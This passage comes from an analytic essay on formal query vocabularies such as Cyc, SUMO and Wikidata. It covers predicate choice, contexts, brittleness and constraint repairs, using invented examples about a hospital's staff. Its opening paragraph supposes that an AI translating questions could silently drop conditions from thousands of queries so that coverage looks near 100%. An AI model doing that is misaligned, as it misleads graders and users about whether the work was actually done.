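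Developers could test this prediction by freezing the vocabulary, collecting the questions people ask in their own words over the following year, and counting how many in each subject can be expressed without new terms. The share should stay high for questions about staffing or geography and fall steeply for subjects that appeared after the freeze, unless the developers can add predicates quickly. Graders would have to reject formulas that omit part of the question, as SRI's missile formula omitted the war. An AI system translating the questions could drop a condition in this way thousands of times, and the share of questions that received a formula would then be close to 100%.

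## Choosing among predicates for one question

A larger vocabulary can express more questions, but it also contains more predicates that seem to fit the same question. A missing predicate may at least stop someone from asking, but a wrong one gives them an answer to a slightly different question, with no sign that anything went wrong. With the invented probabilities for Ada, a payroll clerk who chose hasWorker instead of employsIn would get 0.85 instead of 0.10.

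### Four Wikidata properties for one hospital

A Wikidata editor who wants to link a person to a hospital can use at least four properties: "employer" (P108), "affiliation" (P1416), "position held" (P39) and "member of" (P463). "Affiliation" is meant for ties that need not involve a job or a membership, so it overlaps with the others. This SPARQL query collects people linked to the hospital in any of the four ways:

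```
SELECT DISTINCT ?person WHERE {
  { ?person wdt:P108 wd:StMarys }                 # employer
  UNION { ?person wdt:P1416 wd:StMarys }          # affiliation
  UNION { ?person wdt:P39/wdt:P361 wd:StMarys }   # position held
  UNION { ?person wdt:P463 wd:StMarys }           # member of
}
```

The "position held" line takes two steps because its value is a post, such as medical director of St Mary's, not the hospital. The line works only if an editor has linked the post to the hospital through "part of" (P361). If the editor recorded the hospital in a qualifier instead, this query misses the person.

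Suppose Wikidata linked seven invented people to the hospital, each through only one of these properties.

| Person | Tie with the hospital | Property the editor used |
|---|---|---|
| Bo | nurse on the payroll | employer |
| Finn | doctor on the payroll until 1998 | employer |
| Cleo | salaried medical director | position held |
| Gil | unpaid chair of the trustees | position held |
| Ada | agency nurse | affiliation |
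| Dev | surgeon whose salary a university pays | affiliation |
| Eve | volunteer with the library trolley | member of |

A user wants everyone who has ever been on the hospital's payroll. The right answer is Bo, Finn and Cleo, but no choice of properties returns exactly those three.

| Properties in the query | People returned | Of these, on the payroll | Employees missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| employer | 2 | 2 | Cleo |
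| employer, position held | 4 | 3 | none |
| all four | 7 | 3 | none |

The answer about Ada changes too. `ASK { wd:Ada wdt:P108 wd:StMarys }` returns false, and the same query with P1416 returns true.

Dev's entry differs from Bo's because their ties with the hospital differ. Cleo's differs from Bo's only because her editor recorded her post and left out her employer, perhaps thinking it obvious. Projects with many contributors tend to produce inconsistencies like Cleo's. In *Data Work in Memory Institutions*, Sinha, Acker and Li (2025) interviewed 15 people from 12 libraries, archives and museums that use Wikidata and found few cases of collaboration between institutions, so a museum and an archive could easily settle on different properties for the same kind of job.

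A learned model should have less trouble with Cleo, because if its training data included her salary, it can give employsIn a high probability no matter where an editor recorded the fact. But if developers taught it the predicate from Wikidata entries, it might learn that medical directors rarely have an employer. A better-informed model doesn't help with Ada and Dev, because the user still has to decide which tie the question is about.

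### Near-synonyms in ResearchCyc

ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc that Cycorp released to researchers, had unlinked predicates with similar meanings. Cox (2005), in *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, studied whether ResearchCyc could help a Stanford program decide if one sentence follows from another. Cox chose 20 pairs in which the second sentence did follow but the program had said it didn't, and in which a small piece of common sense or vocabulary seemed to be missing.

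One text described the K Club, a golf club, as the "venue" of the 2006 Ryder Cup, and the task was to infer that the club would "host" it. ResearchCyc translated "venue" into the predicate eventOccursAt and "host" into hostOfEvent, but Cox found no clear connection between the two. In another pair, about the La Scala opera house, it translated "home of" into residesInDwelling and "located in" into objectFoundInLocation, again with no obvious link. Cox suggested turning the predicates back into English phrases and letting the Stanford program compare those, but this would give up much of the benefit of translating into logic.

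Sorting Cox's 20 cases by main obstacle gives a rough idea of how common this was. In about four, ResearchCyc had a suitable term for each side but no useful link between them. In two, it had a link that could help the program. Most of the rest failed earlier, because ResearchCyc lacked a word or the right sense of it. For example, it had "pitcher" only as a container for liquids. The sample is too small and selective to give a rate for Cyc as a whole, but it shows that a vocabulary can have both gaps and near-synonyms.

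An axiom could connect eventOccursAt and hostOfEvent, but it couldn't treat them as equivalent, because a golf club can host a dinner at a hotel. Finding every pair that needs such an axiom is also a large job. By 2017 Cyc had about 42,500 predicates, which makes some 900 million possible pairs. Argument types rule out most of them, such as a relation between two people paired with one between a gas and its temperature, but the pairs that remain are the ones people are most likely to mix up.

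Without an axiom linking the two predicates, a fact stored under hostOfEvent doesn't help answer a query that uses eventOccursAt. A learned model could do better, because it can draw on the same articles about the Ryder Cup for both queries.

Other researchers found it hard to locate the right term at all. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran (2007), in *Experiences Using the ResearchCyc Upper Level Ontology*, reported various problems in using ResearchCyc to improve web searches, and later wrote an article on its usability. *Improving web-query processing through semantic knowledge and user feedback* describes a prototype that expands and refines web searches with ResearchCyc. It calls the use of ResearchCyc successful, but reports that the system gave few synonyms for its concepts and didn't always use the most common words for them. The documentation also left out a programming interface function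 that returned the concepts a word could mean, so the developers found it by reading the source code.

The prototype also counted the meanings a user rejected as evidence against a web page. When a user searching for "Clinton hobbies" chose Bill Clinton, it excluded pages that named his wife or daughter, even though those pages might well describe his hobbies. A query writer can make the same mistake with predicates. If they want employees and exclude everyone with an "affiliation" entry to keep out people like Dev, they will also lose employees for whom editors filled in both properties.

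Better documentation would help with some of this. In *Extending the HPKB-Upper-Level Ontology*, Aitken (1998) extended the general vocabulary used in DARPA's programme and concluded that the key to reusing it was documentation of why its builders designed it as they did. Comments usually define one predicate at a time, but a user choosing between two also needs to know why both exist.

### How physicians chose at the Cleveland Clinic

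Cycorp's system for the Cleveland Clinic dealt with the problem by offering users a short list. Before the system existed, a researcher with a question about patients took it to a medically trained intermediary, who asked what terms such as "recently" meant. A database specialist then wrote the query. Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues (2010), in *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries*, report from email logs that 900 such questions took about a month on average to answer.

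Physicians using the new system, the Semantic Research Assistant, chose among suggested pieces of formula, written in English with blanks. The program found these pieces by searching the physician's question for words and phrases it knew, and a decision tree trained on only 29 example sentences removed unlikely meanings. A mention of the Hancock Model 342R, an artificial heart valve, led it to consider two predicates, valveProsthesisTypeImplanted and valveProsthesisTypeExplanted, because a surgeon may have put the valve in or taken it out. Both take a surgical procedure, a type of valve and a particular valve as arguments, so argument types can't distinguish them.

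Cyc then joined the pieces the physician had chosen. One example in the article combines these two:

```
(and (isa ?EVAL Echocardiogram) (patientTreated ?EVAL ?PATIENT))
(and (cCFLeftVentricleEjectionFraction ?X ?Y) (patientTreated ?X ?W))
```

The first is about a patient who had an ultrasound scan of the heart. The second is about a measurement of how well the heart pumps, and the patient it came from. The program had to work out which variables referred to the same thing. Under Cyc's types, ?W could be the patient but not the scan, since a person isn't an event, and ?X could be the scan but not the patient. That left one sensible combination. Lenat and colleagues say that only one way of fitting the pieces together remained "surprisingly often", but they don't say how often.

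So that the physician could check the result, the program turned the whole formula back into English and drew the events on a timeline. For "patients with x less than 30 days after y in 2009", it drew one timeline with x in 2009 and another with y in 2009. An icon showed the estimated number of answers. The first answers appeared while the search was still running, so a physician who saw the wrong kind of patient could stop and change the question. Clicking on an answer showed the reasoning behind it.

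Cycorp's staff had to connect the physicians' words to the different terms used in the hospital's databases. "Left atrial enlargement", for instance, meant a diameter over 4.2 cm in men and over 3.8 cm in women. Panton and colleagues explain that staff can also describe in CycL what each column of a database means. One specialist then chooses the predicate once for the whole column, whereas Wikidata's editors choose one for each entry.

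Lenat and colleagues report that most questions took one to ten weeks to answer satisfactorily before the system was introduced, and 5 to 50 minutes with it. The clinic had previously handled about 300 new questions a year in the departments concerned. By 2010 the system was processing more than 2,000 queries a week, though some of these were standard queries that it reran regularly, including a set of 275 for a national surgical database.

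These gains are large, but the developers reported them, and they come partly from Cyc and partly from removing most of a slow procedure. A simpler tool that let physicians query the databases themselves might have saved many of the same weeks. The article doesn't report how often the final formula matched what the physician meant. It lists reducing the need for human intermediaries as a goal, so some questions still went through them in 2010.

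The clinic did rely on the wider system that the query tool belonged to, which *SemanticDB* (Pierce, Booth and colleagues, including Lenat, 2012) describes. According to the abstract, the clinic's heart institute had used the system since 2008 for numerous studies, and in 2009 the clinic received certification to submit the system's data to two national quality databases. This is good evidence that the data were sound, but weaker evidence that physicians picked the right pieces, because the routine submissions rerun queries that somebody has already checked.

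The approach also depended on a narrow subject. Cycorp's engineers, with medical advice, decided by hand which predicates each kind of term should bring up. To add cardiac catheterisation, they were entering about 500 concepts and 6,500 assertions. About half of the assertions, six or seven per concept, recorded how doctors refer to the concepts in English and in standard medical codes, so that people could find them. Web-search developers had found this kind of information scarce in ResearchCyc.

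Choosing between employment predicates would be harder, even with the same care. A surgeon knows at once whether a valve went in or came out, but a user who sees "___ is an employee of the hospital" and "___ is affiliated with the hospital" may tick either for Ada, and both would pass the type checks.

### From English to SPARQL

More recent systems let a language model write the query. WikiSP, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, used a fine-tuned model to turn English questions into SPARQL over Wikidata. The researchers replaced property numbers with names, so the model wrote "employer" instead of P108. WikiSP answered 65% of its test questions correctly. SPINACH, a 2024 Stanford system, looked up entries, ran trial queries and revised them, more like a person exploring the database. Its test questions came from a Wikidata page where users ask for help with difficult queries. Language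 models have improved a great deal since then, so these systems are a poor guide to how often a current one would fail.

An overall score also hides which kind of error a system made. Four kinds can occur with a question about the hospital's employees:

- In an error of grammar, such as a missing bracket, the database rejects the query and the system can try again.
- In an error of logic, the query might ask for people who are employees and trustees when the user wanted either. Someone who knows SPARQL can spot this without knowing anything about the hospital.
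- With a wrong property, the query runs and looks sensible, but it asks about affiliation when the user meant employment.
- With inconsistent modelling, the query uses the right property and still misses Cleo, because her editor used another one.

A researcher could separate the last two kinds from the rest by changing only the properties in each failed query. If that gives the right answer, the grammar and logic were correct. A person would then have to compare the original property with the question to see whether the system chose badly or the entries were inconsistent. Sometimes the question is ambiguous instead. A benchmark usually has one reference query per question, so if the query's author read "work for" as employment, a system that read it as affiliation is marked wrong even though the English allows both.

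Stronger models should make fewer errors of grammar and logic, but they may not get much better at asking which property the user meant. In the 2026 text-to-SQL test, models often gave only one reading of a question even when they could work out several. Trial queries, as in SPINACH, can show how editors have recorded a certain kind of fact, but not whether the user wants to know who pays a nurse or who directs her work.

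### More terms and harder choices

Adding predicates to a vocabulary increases its coverage but may make users less likely to choose the right one. Let $s(n)$ be the share of uses that $n$ predicates cover, and $c(n)$ the chance that a user picks the right predicate when the vocabulary includes it. Users then pick the right predicate in a share $s(n) \times c(n)$ of all uses. This share rises only while $s(n)$ grows by a larger proportion than $c(n)$ falls.

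The next table uses $s(n)$ from the long-tail calculation in the last section. The accuracy figures are invented, starting at 95% for 1,000 relations and falling ten points at each step. The other columns are rounded.

| Relations | Right relation | Wrong relation | No relation available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 3% | 38% |
| 3,000 | 60% | 11% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| 30,000 | 59% | 32% | 10% |

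On these assumptions, people are no more likely to find the relation they need in a vocabulary 30 times larger. The main effect is that they ask some questions wrongly that they couldn't have asked before, and those mistakes are harder to notice than a missing relation. But if accuracy fell by only two points at each step, people would end up with the right relation 80% of the time at 30,000 relations, and the larger vocabulary would clearly be better. So the size of the vocabulary matters less than how fast accuracy falls as relations are added, and the Cyc and Wikidata work described here doesn't include a measurement of that rate.

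Before committing to a large vocabulary, developers could measure how accurately people choose predicates from it. They could give several people the same English question, with the situation that prompted it, and ask each to choose a predicate from lists of increasing size. Accuracy should fall most for relations that link the same kinds of thing, such as a person and an organisation, because argument types don't help to distinguish them. It should fall least where the user already knows the difference, as with relations between a surgical procedure and a valve.

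## Hidden assumptions, contexts and failed inference

A user can pick the right predicate and still get a wrong answer, because the people who wrote the predicate or its rules assumed something that doesn't hold in the user's case. A system is brittle if it confidently gives wrong answers in cases just outside the ones its developers had in mind. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) uses the word more broadly to include systems that give no answer.

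In 1995 Lenat gave as an example of common sense that people can usually see one another's noses but not one another's hearts. This doesn't hold in total darkness, when nobody can see a nose, or during heart surgery, when the surgeon can see the patient's heart but not the nurses' masked noses. A program that stored Lenat's rule without its assumptions would get both cases wrong.

### Contexts and how statements move between them

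Cyc's staff at first made assertions as independent of their circumstances as they could and put them all in one pool. They later gave CycL a way to tag each assertion with one or more contexts, which Cyc calls microtheories. A context is a named set of assumptions under which a group of statements is true, so Cyc's staff need to write those assumptions only once. For example, Cycorp's context for normal physical conditions assumes temperatures and pressures normal for the Earth's surface today, and it includes the statement that fluorine is a gas.

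R. V. Guha, Lenat's colleague on Cyc, worked out a logic for this in his 1991 Stanford thesis. Its central notation is ist(*c*, *p*), which means that statement *p* is true in context *c*. In simplified form, the two statements about noses become:

```
ist(Daylight, canSee(x, noseOf(y)))
ist(Darkness, not canSee(x, z))
```

These don't contradict each other, because neither context contains both statements. A program that wants to use the daylight statement in the dark has to import it by a rule. The rule finds the assumptions that the two contexts don't share and attaches them as conditions:

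```
ist(Darkness, adequateLight -> canSee(x, noseOf(y)))
```

The result is true in the dark and leads to no false conclusions, because its condition is false. Assumptions that both contexts share, such as that the people involved are sighted, don't need to be carried across.

The method uses only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. For the context about noses, Lenat assumes that the people are more or less healthy, sane and sighted, that none is a baby, and that there is enough light, "and so on". A well-lit operating theatre can meet every condition he names. Unless "and so on" includes uncovered faces, Cyc would conclude that a surgeon can see the masked nurses' noses.

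Users also have to choose a context for each query. By 1995 Cyc had dozens of general contexts and hundreds of specialised ones, for situations such as weddings, driving and a company's personnel department. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) cites a report that the context hierarchy was 50 levels deep in places, and asks whether that was a feature or carelessness. A query asked in a general context can't use statements from the specialised contexts below it, so a user could choose the right predicate but get no answer because they asked in the wrong context.

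### Defaults and arguments

Contexts can't handle every exception, since nobody would create one for each dog that has lost a leg. Most statements in Cyc are therefore true by default, and more specific knowledge can override them. For example, "Birds fly" has exceptions for penguins and birds with broken wings.

When defaults conflict, Cyc collects the arguments for and against a conclusion, discards any that contradict themselves, and compares the rest. Suppose the question is whether a surgeon can see a patient's heart. The rule that people can't see one another's hearts is an argument against, and a rule about open-heart operations is an argument for. A further statement can give the rule about operations precedence. If strong arguments on both sides can't be ranked, Cyc accepts neither the conclusion nor its opposite.

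This scheme replaced Cyc's numerical certainty factors. Lenat objected that any two numbers can be compared, so someone who gives a new rule a certainty of 0.99982 has ranked it against every other rule in the system, including thousands they have never read. With 100,000 rules, that implies a comparison for each of about 5 billion pairs. Builders of expert systems ended up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places so that one rule would narrowly beat another. Under Lenat's scheme, people rank two assertions only when they have a reason to.

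The drawback is that a ranking doesn't give probabilities. X can be more likely than Y whether X has a probability of 0.9 or 0.001, so a guardrail that blocks actions above some probability of harm couldn't use the ranking.

### Qualifiers and ranks in Wikidata

Wikidata has no contexts in Cyc's sense. Instead, editors can add qualifiers to a single statement, such as start and end dates, and references to record its source. They can also rank a statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. They use the deprecated rank for statements they consider wrong but want to keep on record.

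The prefix `wdt:`, which the earlier queries about the hospital used, returns only the best-ranked statements for a property. Finn was a doctor on the hospital's payroll until 1998. If he then joined a clinic, `ASK { wd:Finn wdt:P108 wd:StMarys }` returns false if an editor marked the clinic as preferred, and true if nobody set a rank. The answer depends on whether an editor ranked his current job first, even though neither the query nor the property includes a date.

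A query that makes the year explicit has to look inside the statement:

```
ASK {
  wd:Ada p:P108 ?job .
  ?job ps:P108 wd:StMarys ; pq:P580 ?start .
  OPTIONAL { ?job pq:P582 ?end }
  FILTER (YEAR(?start) <= 2024 &&
          (!BOUND(?end) || YEAR(?end) >= 2024))
}
```

The query matches jobs at the hospital that began in 2024 or earlier and did not end before 2024. It still relies on assumptions. It treats a job with no end date as ongoing, though perhaps nobody entered the date. It ignores jobs without a start date. And because `p:` reaches statements of every rank, it would accept statements that editors had deprecated as errors.

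The inventor Danny Hillis, who says he hired Lenat for an earlier encyclopedia project that Cyc grew out of, prefers to record who said what. In a 2016 interview, he called it a mistake to make Cyc logically consistent, and said this made information harder and harder to add without breaking the system. His own later project stored claims such as "this person said that Taiwan is a province of China" and left the contradictions for later. His criticism is unfair to Cyc after it adopted contexts, because Cycorp requires consistency only within a context and can keep two experts' conflicting rules side by side. Hillis is right that his records are easier to add, but a program can't conclude anything about Taiwan from them until somebody decides whom to believe. The training format for Scientist AI, which stores the neighbour's post about Ada as something the neighbour said, leaves that decision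 to the trained model.

### Ada's question with its assumptions written out

The sentence "Ada works for St Mary's" could appear in two of the hospital's own records. On the ward rota for March 2024, "works for" means that she takes shifts from the ward manager. In the pay office it means that the hospital pays her wages. A careful import rule turns the rota's statement into something narrower:

```
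ist(WardRota, worksFor(x, StMarys)) -> directsWorkOf(StMarys, x, March2024)
```

Without the rule, a program that copied the statement straight into the pay office's context would conclude that the hospital owed Ada a salary.

The year needs the same treatment. Apart from the choice between part of 2024 and all of it, a British pay office might mean the tax year, which starts in April, so that a job that ended in February 2024 would belong to the year before. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that whatever tie Ada had with the hospital in 2024, there is a 40% chance that it lasted the whole calendar year. The earlier probabilities then become:

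| What "work for" means | At some point in 2024 | Throughout 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| On the hospital's payroll | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Did paid work there | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Worked there on any terms | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The model's beliefs about Ada are the same in all six cells. If a vocabulary offers employsIn(organisation, person, year) with a comment that defines "employs" but not the year, the user still can't tell which column the answer comes from.

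### How Cyc answered a query

To find out whether the hospital has Bo as a worker, a user writes a query in CycL and names the context to ask it in, which determines the statements Cyc may use. Cyc passes the query to its inference modules, small programs that each handle certain kinds of problem, and picks one or two of those that can help. In this case, one module would use the fact that employees is a narrower predicate than hasWorkers to reduce the query to whether the hospital employs Bo. Cyc would then pass that smaller problem to all the modules, and one would find the answer among the stored facts. Cyc also looks for arguments against the answer before returning it.

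The modules exist because general-purpose proof search is slow. Cycorp gives the example of proving that dogs are at least partly tangible. About a dozen links connect Dog to PartiallyTangible, through classes such as Mammal and Animal. If each class had three broader classes directly above it, a program that tried each twelve-link chain separately could have to check 3<sup>12</sup>, or 531,441, chains. A module can work out the whole hierarchy in advance and then answer in one step.

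Some of Cyc's 1,100 or so modules are general, such as those for hierarchies, and others do one job, such as balancing chemical equations. According to Cycorp, the system spends about 90% of its time on these modules, 9% on rules that decide whether to change tactics, for example by trying to disprove a statement instead of proving it, and 1% on whether to change its whole strategy. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, thinks that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Lenat later focused on knowledge instead, but the need for so many modules suggests that search remained a large part of the work.

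Even with all these modules, Cyc was incomplete, because Lenat had given up completeness for a more expressive language. A proof method is complete if it can find a proof of everything that follows from the axioms. Complete methods exist for first-order logic, but they may run forever on a statement that doesn't follow. No complete method exists for full higher-order logic.

When Cyc doesn't confirm a statement, the statement may be false, the knowledge may be missing, or the search may have failed. Davis says a search can fail because the inference methods are too weak, the calculation takes too long, or Cyc selects an invalid answer. A user who sees only the result can't tell which of these happened.

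### Pratt's questions

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project with a prepared list of questions. According to a summary of Pratt's report in the mailing-list post *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Finney, 2001), he hardly used the list because it soon became clear that the questions were far beyond Cyc.

| Cyc knew | Cyc did not know |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
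| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| How the planets compare in size | How big any of them is |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

The problem with bread arose because Cyc lacked a general rule that food and drink are normally separate. That rule would have settled the matter for bread and for thousands of other foods. Lenat's article from the following year describes a rule of this kind for occupations, so the technique was available, but nobody had applied it to food. Finney's impression was that few of Cyc's facts led to further conclusions, so the answer to a question often depended on whether someone had typed it in.

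Pratt's visit was an informal, unscored demonstration, and Finney's account of it is second-hand. Cyc then had half a million rules, shortly after the staff had cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundant entries. But Finney found no sign that the project had invited Pratt or another outsider back to see whether Cyc had improved.

Early in 2023 somebody put Pratt's questions to ChatGPT. The forum thread *AI humor of the day* quotes one of its answers, that San Francisco is not west of New York. Most of Cyc's failures were gaps in its knowledge, whereas here ChatGPT stated something false. Newer models do far better, so this mistake is weak evidence about them.

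### A chemistry exam

Project Halo was a more formal test of whether programs that reason with hand-written knowledge could answer exam questions they had not seen. Vulcan, Paul Allen's investment company, started it in 2002. Three teams took part: Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and SRI with partners from Boeing and the University of Texas. Each had four months to encode 70 pages of a first-year college chemistry textbook, which contained nearly 100 distinct laws. Vulcan chose chemistry partly because these pages didn't require a program to read diagrams or reason about uncertainty.

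The systems answered between 30% and 50% of the exam questions correctly, about as well as the median student. UT Austin's *Project Halo* says the pilot proved that such systems can perform very well on hard, novel questions. That claim is generous given these scores, though the teams had very little time.

Ontoprise's team first encoded the textbook and practised on its exercises. The system then covered around 30% of 50 unfamiliar sample questions from Vulcan. The engineers revised it until it covered around 70%, but on the final exam, which was also unfamiliar, all three systems scored between 30% and 50%. Cycorp encoded general principles first to avoid fitting its work too closely to the samples, but had to redo much of that work when it turned to actual questions. Cyc also lost marks for its explanations, which were seldom wrong but buried the chemistry under pages of arithmetic.

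One of Ontoprise's rules shows how an assumption can hide inside a correct answer. The question gives the concentration of an acid, 0.2 moles per litre, and its pH of 3, and asks for the acid's dissociation constant, which measures how readily it splits into ions:

$$K_a = \frac{[H^+][A^-]}{[HA]} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.001}{0.2} = 0.000005.$$

The pH gives the concentration of hydrogen ions, [H⁺]. The system assumes that the concentration of the other ion, [A⁻], is the same, because each molecule of this kind of acid releases one of each. That is right if the acid is the only source of both ions. But if someone has also dissolved 0.2 moles per litre of the acid's sodium salt, as chemists do to keep a solution's pH steady, then [A⁻] is about 0.2, and a pH of 3 implies a constant of about 0.001, which is 200 times the system's answer. The system would give its wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty,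 even though chemistry courses usually teach such mixtures soon after this material. If the question gives only a concentration and a pH, nothing in it shows that the salt is present, so a better reasoner could make the same mistake.

### Contradictions in SUMO

Cyc can tolerate contradictions because of its contexts and arguments. SUMO's formulas are closer to ordinary logic, in which a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Suppose a set of axioms implies both "Eve is unemployed" and "Eve is not unemployed". The first implies "Eve is unemployed or the hospital is a bed", since an "or" statement needs only one true part. The second rules out "Eve is unemployed", so the hospital must be a bed. The same steps can prove any other statement.

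Automatic theorem provers are good at finding such contradictions, and researchers have used them on SUMO several times. Adam Pease, who leads SUMO's development, worked with theorem-proving researchers to translate it for their programs, and SUMO problems became part of their annual competition in 2008. Javier Álvez, Paqui Lucio and German Rigau translated about 88% of SUMO's axioms into first-order logic, used provers to find and repair significant design flaws, and published the result as Adimen-SUMO.

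Part of the translators' work was to make argument types explicit. A person who reads "whatever is not alive is dead" in a section about organisms understands that the rule covers only organisms, but a theorem prover also applies it to chairs. SUMO states the types in separate domain statements, so a translation has to copy them into each axiom as conditions, or the prover will draw conclusions the author never intended.

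A vague predicate can cause a contradiction, as it does with Eve, who is unemployed and pushes the library trolley as a volunteer. One author writes an axiom that SUMO actually contains, that unemployed people have no employer. Another, who reads "employs" loosely, writes that an organisation employs everyone who works for it. Each rule is reasonable on its author's reading, but together they imply that Eve both has and lacks an employer. Davis suspects that Cyc has similar problems, with one assertion true under one reading of a symbol and another true under a slightly different reading, and says that only very careful analysis would find them. A prover detects such a problem only when the readings lead to a contradiction, so it would have found nothing wrong with these two rules if nobody had entered an unemployed volunteer.

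### Which failures a query language inherits

Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written for the research agency DARPA, blames Cyc's limits mainly on "the brittleness of symbolic logic". But the examples fall into two groups that need different fixes. Inference brittleness comes from deriving answers with hand-written rules, which fails when a rule is missing, the search stops too early, or two rules contradict each other. Predicate brittleness occurs when a question or statement depends on circumstances it doesn't mention. Gunning's explanation, that people's questions never quite match Cyc's precise concepts, mostly describes predicate brittleness.

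A useful test is to imagine a well-informed learned model that receives the same formal question.

| Failure | Kind | Would the model still have the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc can't tell that bread is not a drink | inference | probably not |
| Cyc runs out of time on a proof | inference | no, though it may have gaps of its own |
| A contradiction lets SUMO prove anything | inference | no, unless developers use the axioms to derive answers |
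| The acid's question doesn't mention the salt | predicate | yes |
| Wikidata's employer query doesn't mention a year | predicate | yes |

A formal query language should therefore inherit almost all of the brittleness that comes from predicates, and little of the brittleness that comes from inference. Lenat's example of a simple question that needs context is "What is Flight 803's destination?" The answer differs between today's plane, which air traffic control has just diverted to Chicago, and the daily scheduled service. The formal query destination(Flight803, ?place) is still ambiguous, because it fits both readings. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, found 247 questions generated from Cyc about whether an object would probably be damaged when it hit concrete, but for an object such as a mug, the answer depends on how far it fell.

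A learned model will usually fill in ordinary circumstances, as a person would, so it should be wrong less often than Cyc. But the user won't see what it filled in. Brachman and Levesque complain that logic systems are "fact calculators" that leave the situation and the goals in the user's head. That is fine for a system meant only to answer questions, but the query still has to include the situation. Bengio's design allows for this, since every question comes with a context. Developers could measure how much unstated assumptions matter by asking each query twice, once as written and once with the usual assumptions spelled out. A large gap between the two probabilities would suggest that a predicate's comment needs another sentence.

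Inference can become brittle again if developers use axioms to correct the model's answers, as Soru proposes. Cyc's axiom that employment is asymmetric is wrong about the two neighbours who pay each other for gardening and piano lessons. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that each neighbour employs the other. Under the axiom the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a correction to the nearest permitted values would reduce both to 0.5. This would make a good answer useless because the axiom's author overlooked such cases. Enforcing only axioms with no exceptions would avoid this, but few of Cyc's would qualify.

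## Errors, revisions and abandoned vocabularies

When a predicate's author overlooks a circumstance, the predicate needs a better comment or a narrower rule, so a vocabulary in use needs regular repair. Repairs take labour and can change what a question means. Wikidata has the longest public record of them. OpenCyc and Freebase, a public database that Google closed, show what users can salvage when repairs stop.

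### Six million warnings

Wikidata had grown to more than 120 million entities by 2025, according to Zhao and Takeda. *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) counted 4.2 million classes in Wikidata as of 9 May 2026, 93% of which had no instances. The class hierarchy was tangled. "Film", for example, came under "visual work", "audiovisual work", "video work" and "video and/or audio work". It also came under "condition", because an editor had made "video work" a subclass of "video recording", which Wikidata describes as a technique.

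A class with no instances is not always a mistake. A class of teaspoons would be empty in a database because hardly anyone records individual teaspoons. It could still be useful in a vocabulary meant only for asking questions, since a learned model can estimate whether there is a teaspoon in a kitchen drawer.

Peng and colleagues also put the number of type-constraint violations, where the subject or value of a statement belongs to the wrong class for its property, at about 6 million. For example, Wikidata lists *The Mask* as the "notable work" of Max, a dog who appeared in the film. The constraint on that property allowed humans, animal actors and several other classes, but Max's entry made him only an "individual animal". The statement is valid, as are many others that break a constraint, so the 6 million violations are warnings, an unknown number of which are errors.

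The warnings are still informative. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared 311 weekly copies of Wikidata going back to 2014 and found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not restored. Among statements with a mandatory type constraint, 33% of the removed ones broke it, compared with 0.08% of those still in place. For ordinary type constraints, the figures were 15% and 0.76%. Part of this gap may exist because editors use the warnings to decide what to remove, but it would be hard to explain if most warnings were noise.

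Some constraints were out of date. The property "towards" was meant for transport stops, and all 64 statements that used it broke its type constraint. In 28 of them, editors had used it for the direction of blood flow in a vein. Adding veins to the constraint would clear all 28 with one edit. Shenoy and colleagues estimated that fixing every type violation one at a time would take about 4.7 million edits. At one minute each, that is 39 person-years, not counting any discussion.

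### Rules written only in English

The published counts of violations are hard to compare, so they don't show that violations rose and then fell sharply. The estimate by Shenoy and colleagues, for the start of 2021, leaves out properties that hold external identifiers, which are most of Wikidata's properties. A later study found 34.3 million violations in 2023, apparently with those properties included, but it counted only violations of constraints on a statement's subject. Peng and colleagues' 2026 figure is 6 million, and they don't say which statements it covers.

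Counts also differ because Wikidata defines its constraint types in ordinary language, which people interpret differently. *Formalizing and validating Wikidata's property constraints using SHACL and SPARQL* (Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues, 2024) translates all 32 types into SPARQL queries that detect violations. It also finds that the core of SHACL, the standard language for checking databases of this kind, can't express two of the types and handles another four only partly or awkwardly.

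They then compared their results with Wikidata's own violation reports. For the property "applies to part", the reports gave 516,308 violations of a rule that allows only listed values, while the query found 194. The reports included cases where an editor had used the property as a qualifier. The query excluded these cases, as did the warnings on Wikidata's item pages.

A rule about population figures caused a similar disagreement. It allows several values for "male population" as long as an editor marks one as preferred. The reports listed 5,073 items as breaking the rule, but 4,841 of these had a preferred value, so only 232 broke it. Wikidata's constraints were meant to make the use of properties more precise, but they left details unstated, as the properties had.

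### Changing the rule instead of the entry

Wikidata editors can clear a constraint violation by correcting the entry or by changing the constraint. Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, compared copies of Wikidata from 2019 and 2023 to see which editors had done. About 2.6 million violations of subject-type constraints had disappeared. Editors had given the item a suitable class in 12% of these cases and deleted the statement in 4%. Far more often, they had replaced a term in the constraint (63%), added a term to it (31%) or added a link to the class hierarchy (35%). The shares overlap because two edits can clear the same violation, and comparing two dates doesn't show which edit came first.

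Changing a rule is often right, as it would be for the veins, but it can make the number of violations a poor measure of quality. "Position held" used to require a qualifier called "point in time". When editors dropped that requirement, 375,000 violations disappeared, but no statement about an office-holder became more accurate. New editors are no longer prompted to add a date, so a search for the mayors of 2015 by that qualifier may miss some of their entries.

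The rule for "cast member" requires each actor's entry to list an occupation from an approved set. Between 2019 and 2023, editors added 14 occupations to the set and removed two. These changes cleared 396,000 violations, but 863,000 new ones appeared. Adding an occupation can only clear violations, so the new ones must have come mainly from the two removals and from new or altered entries.

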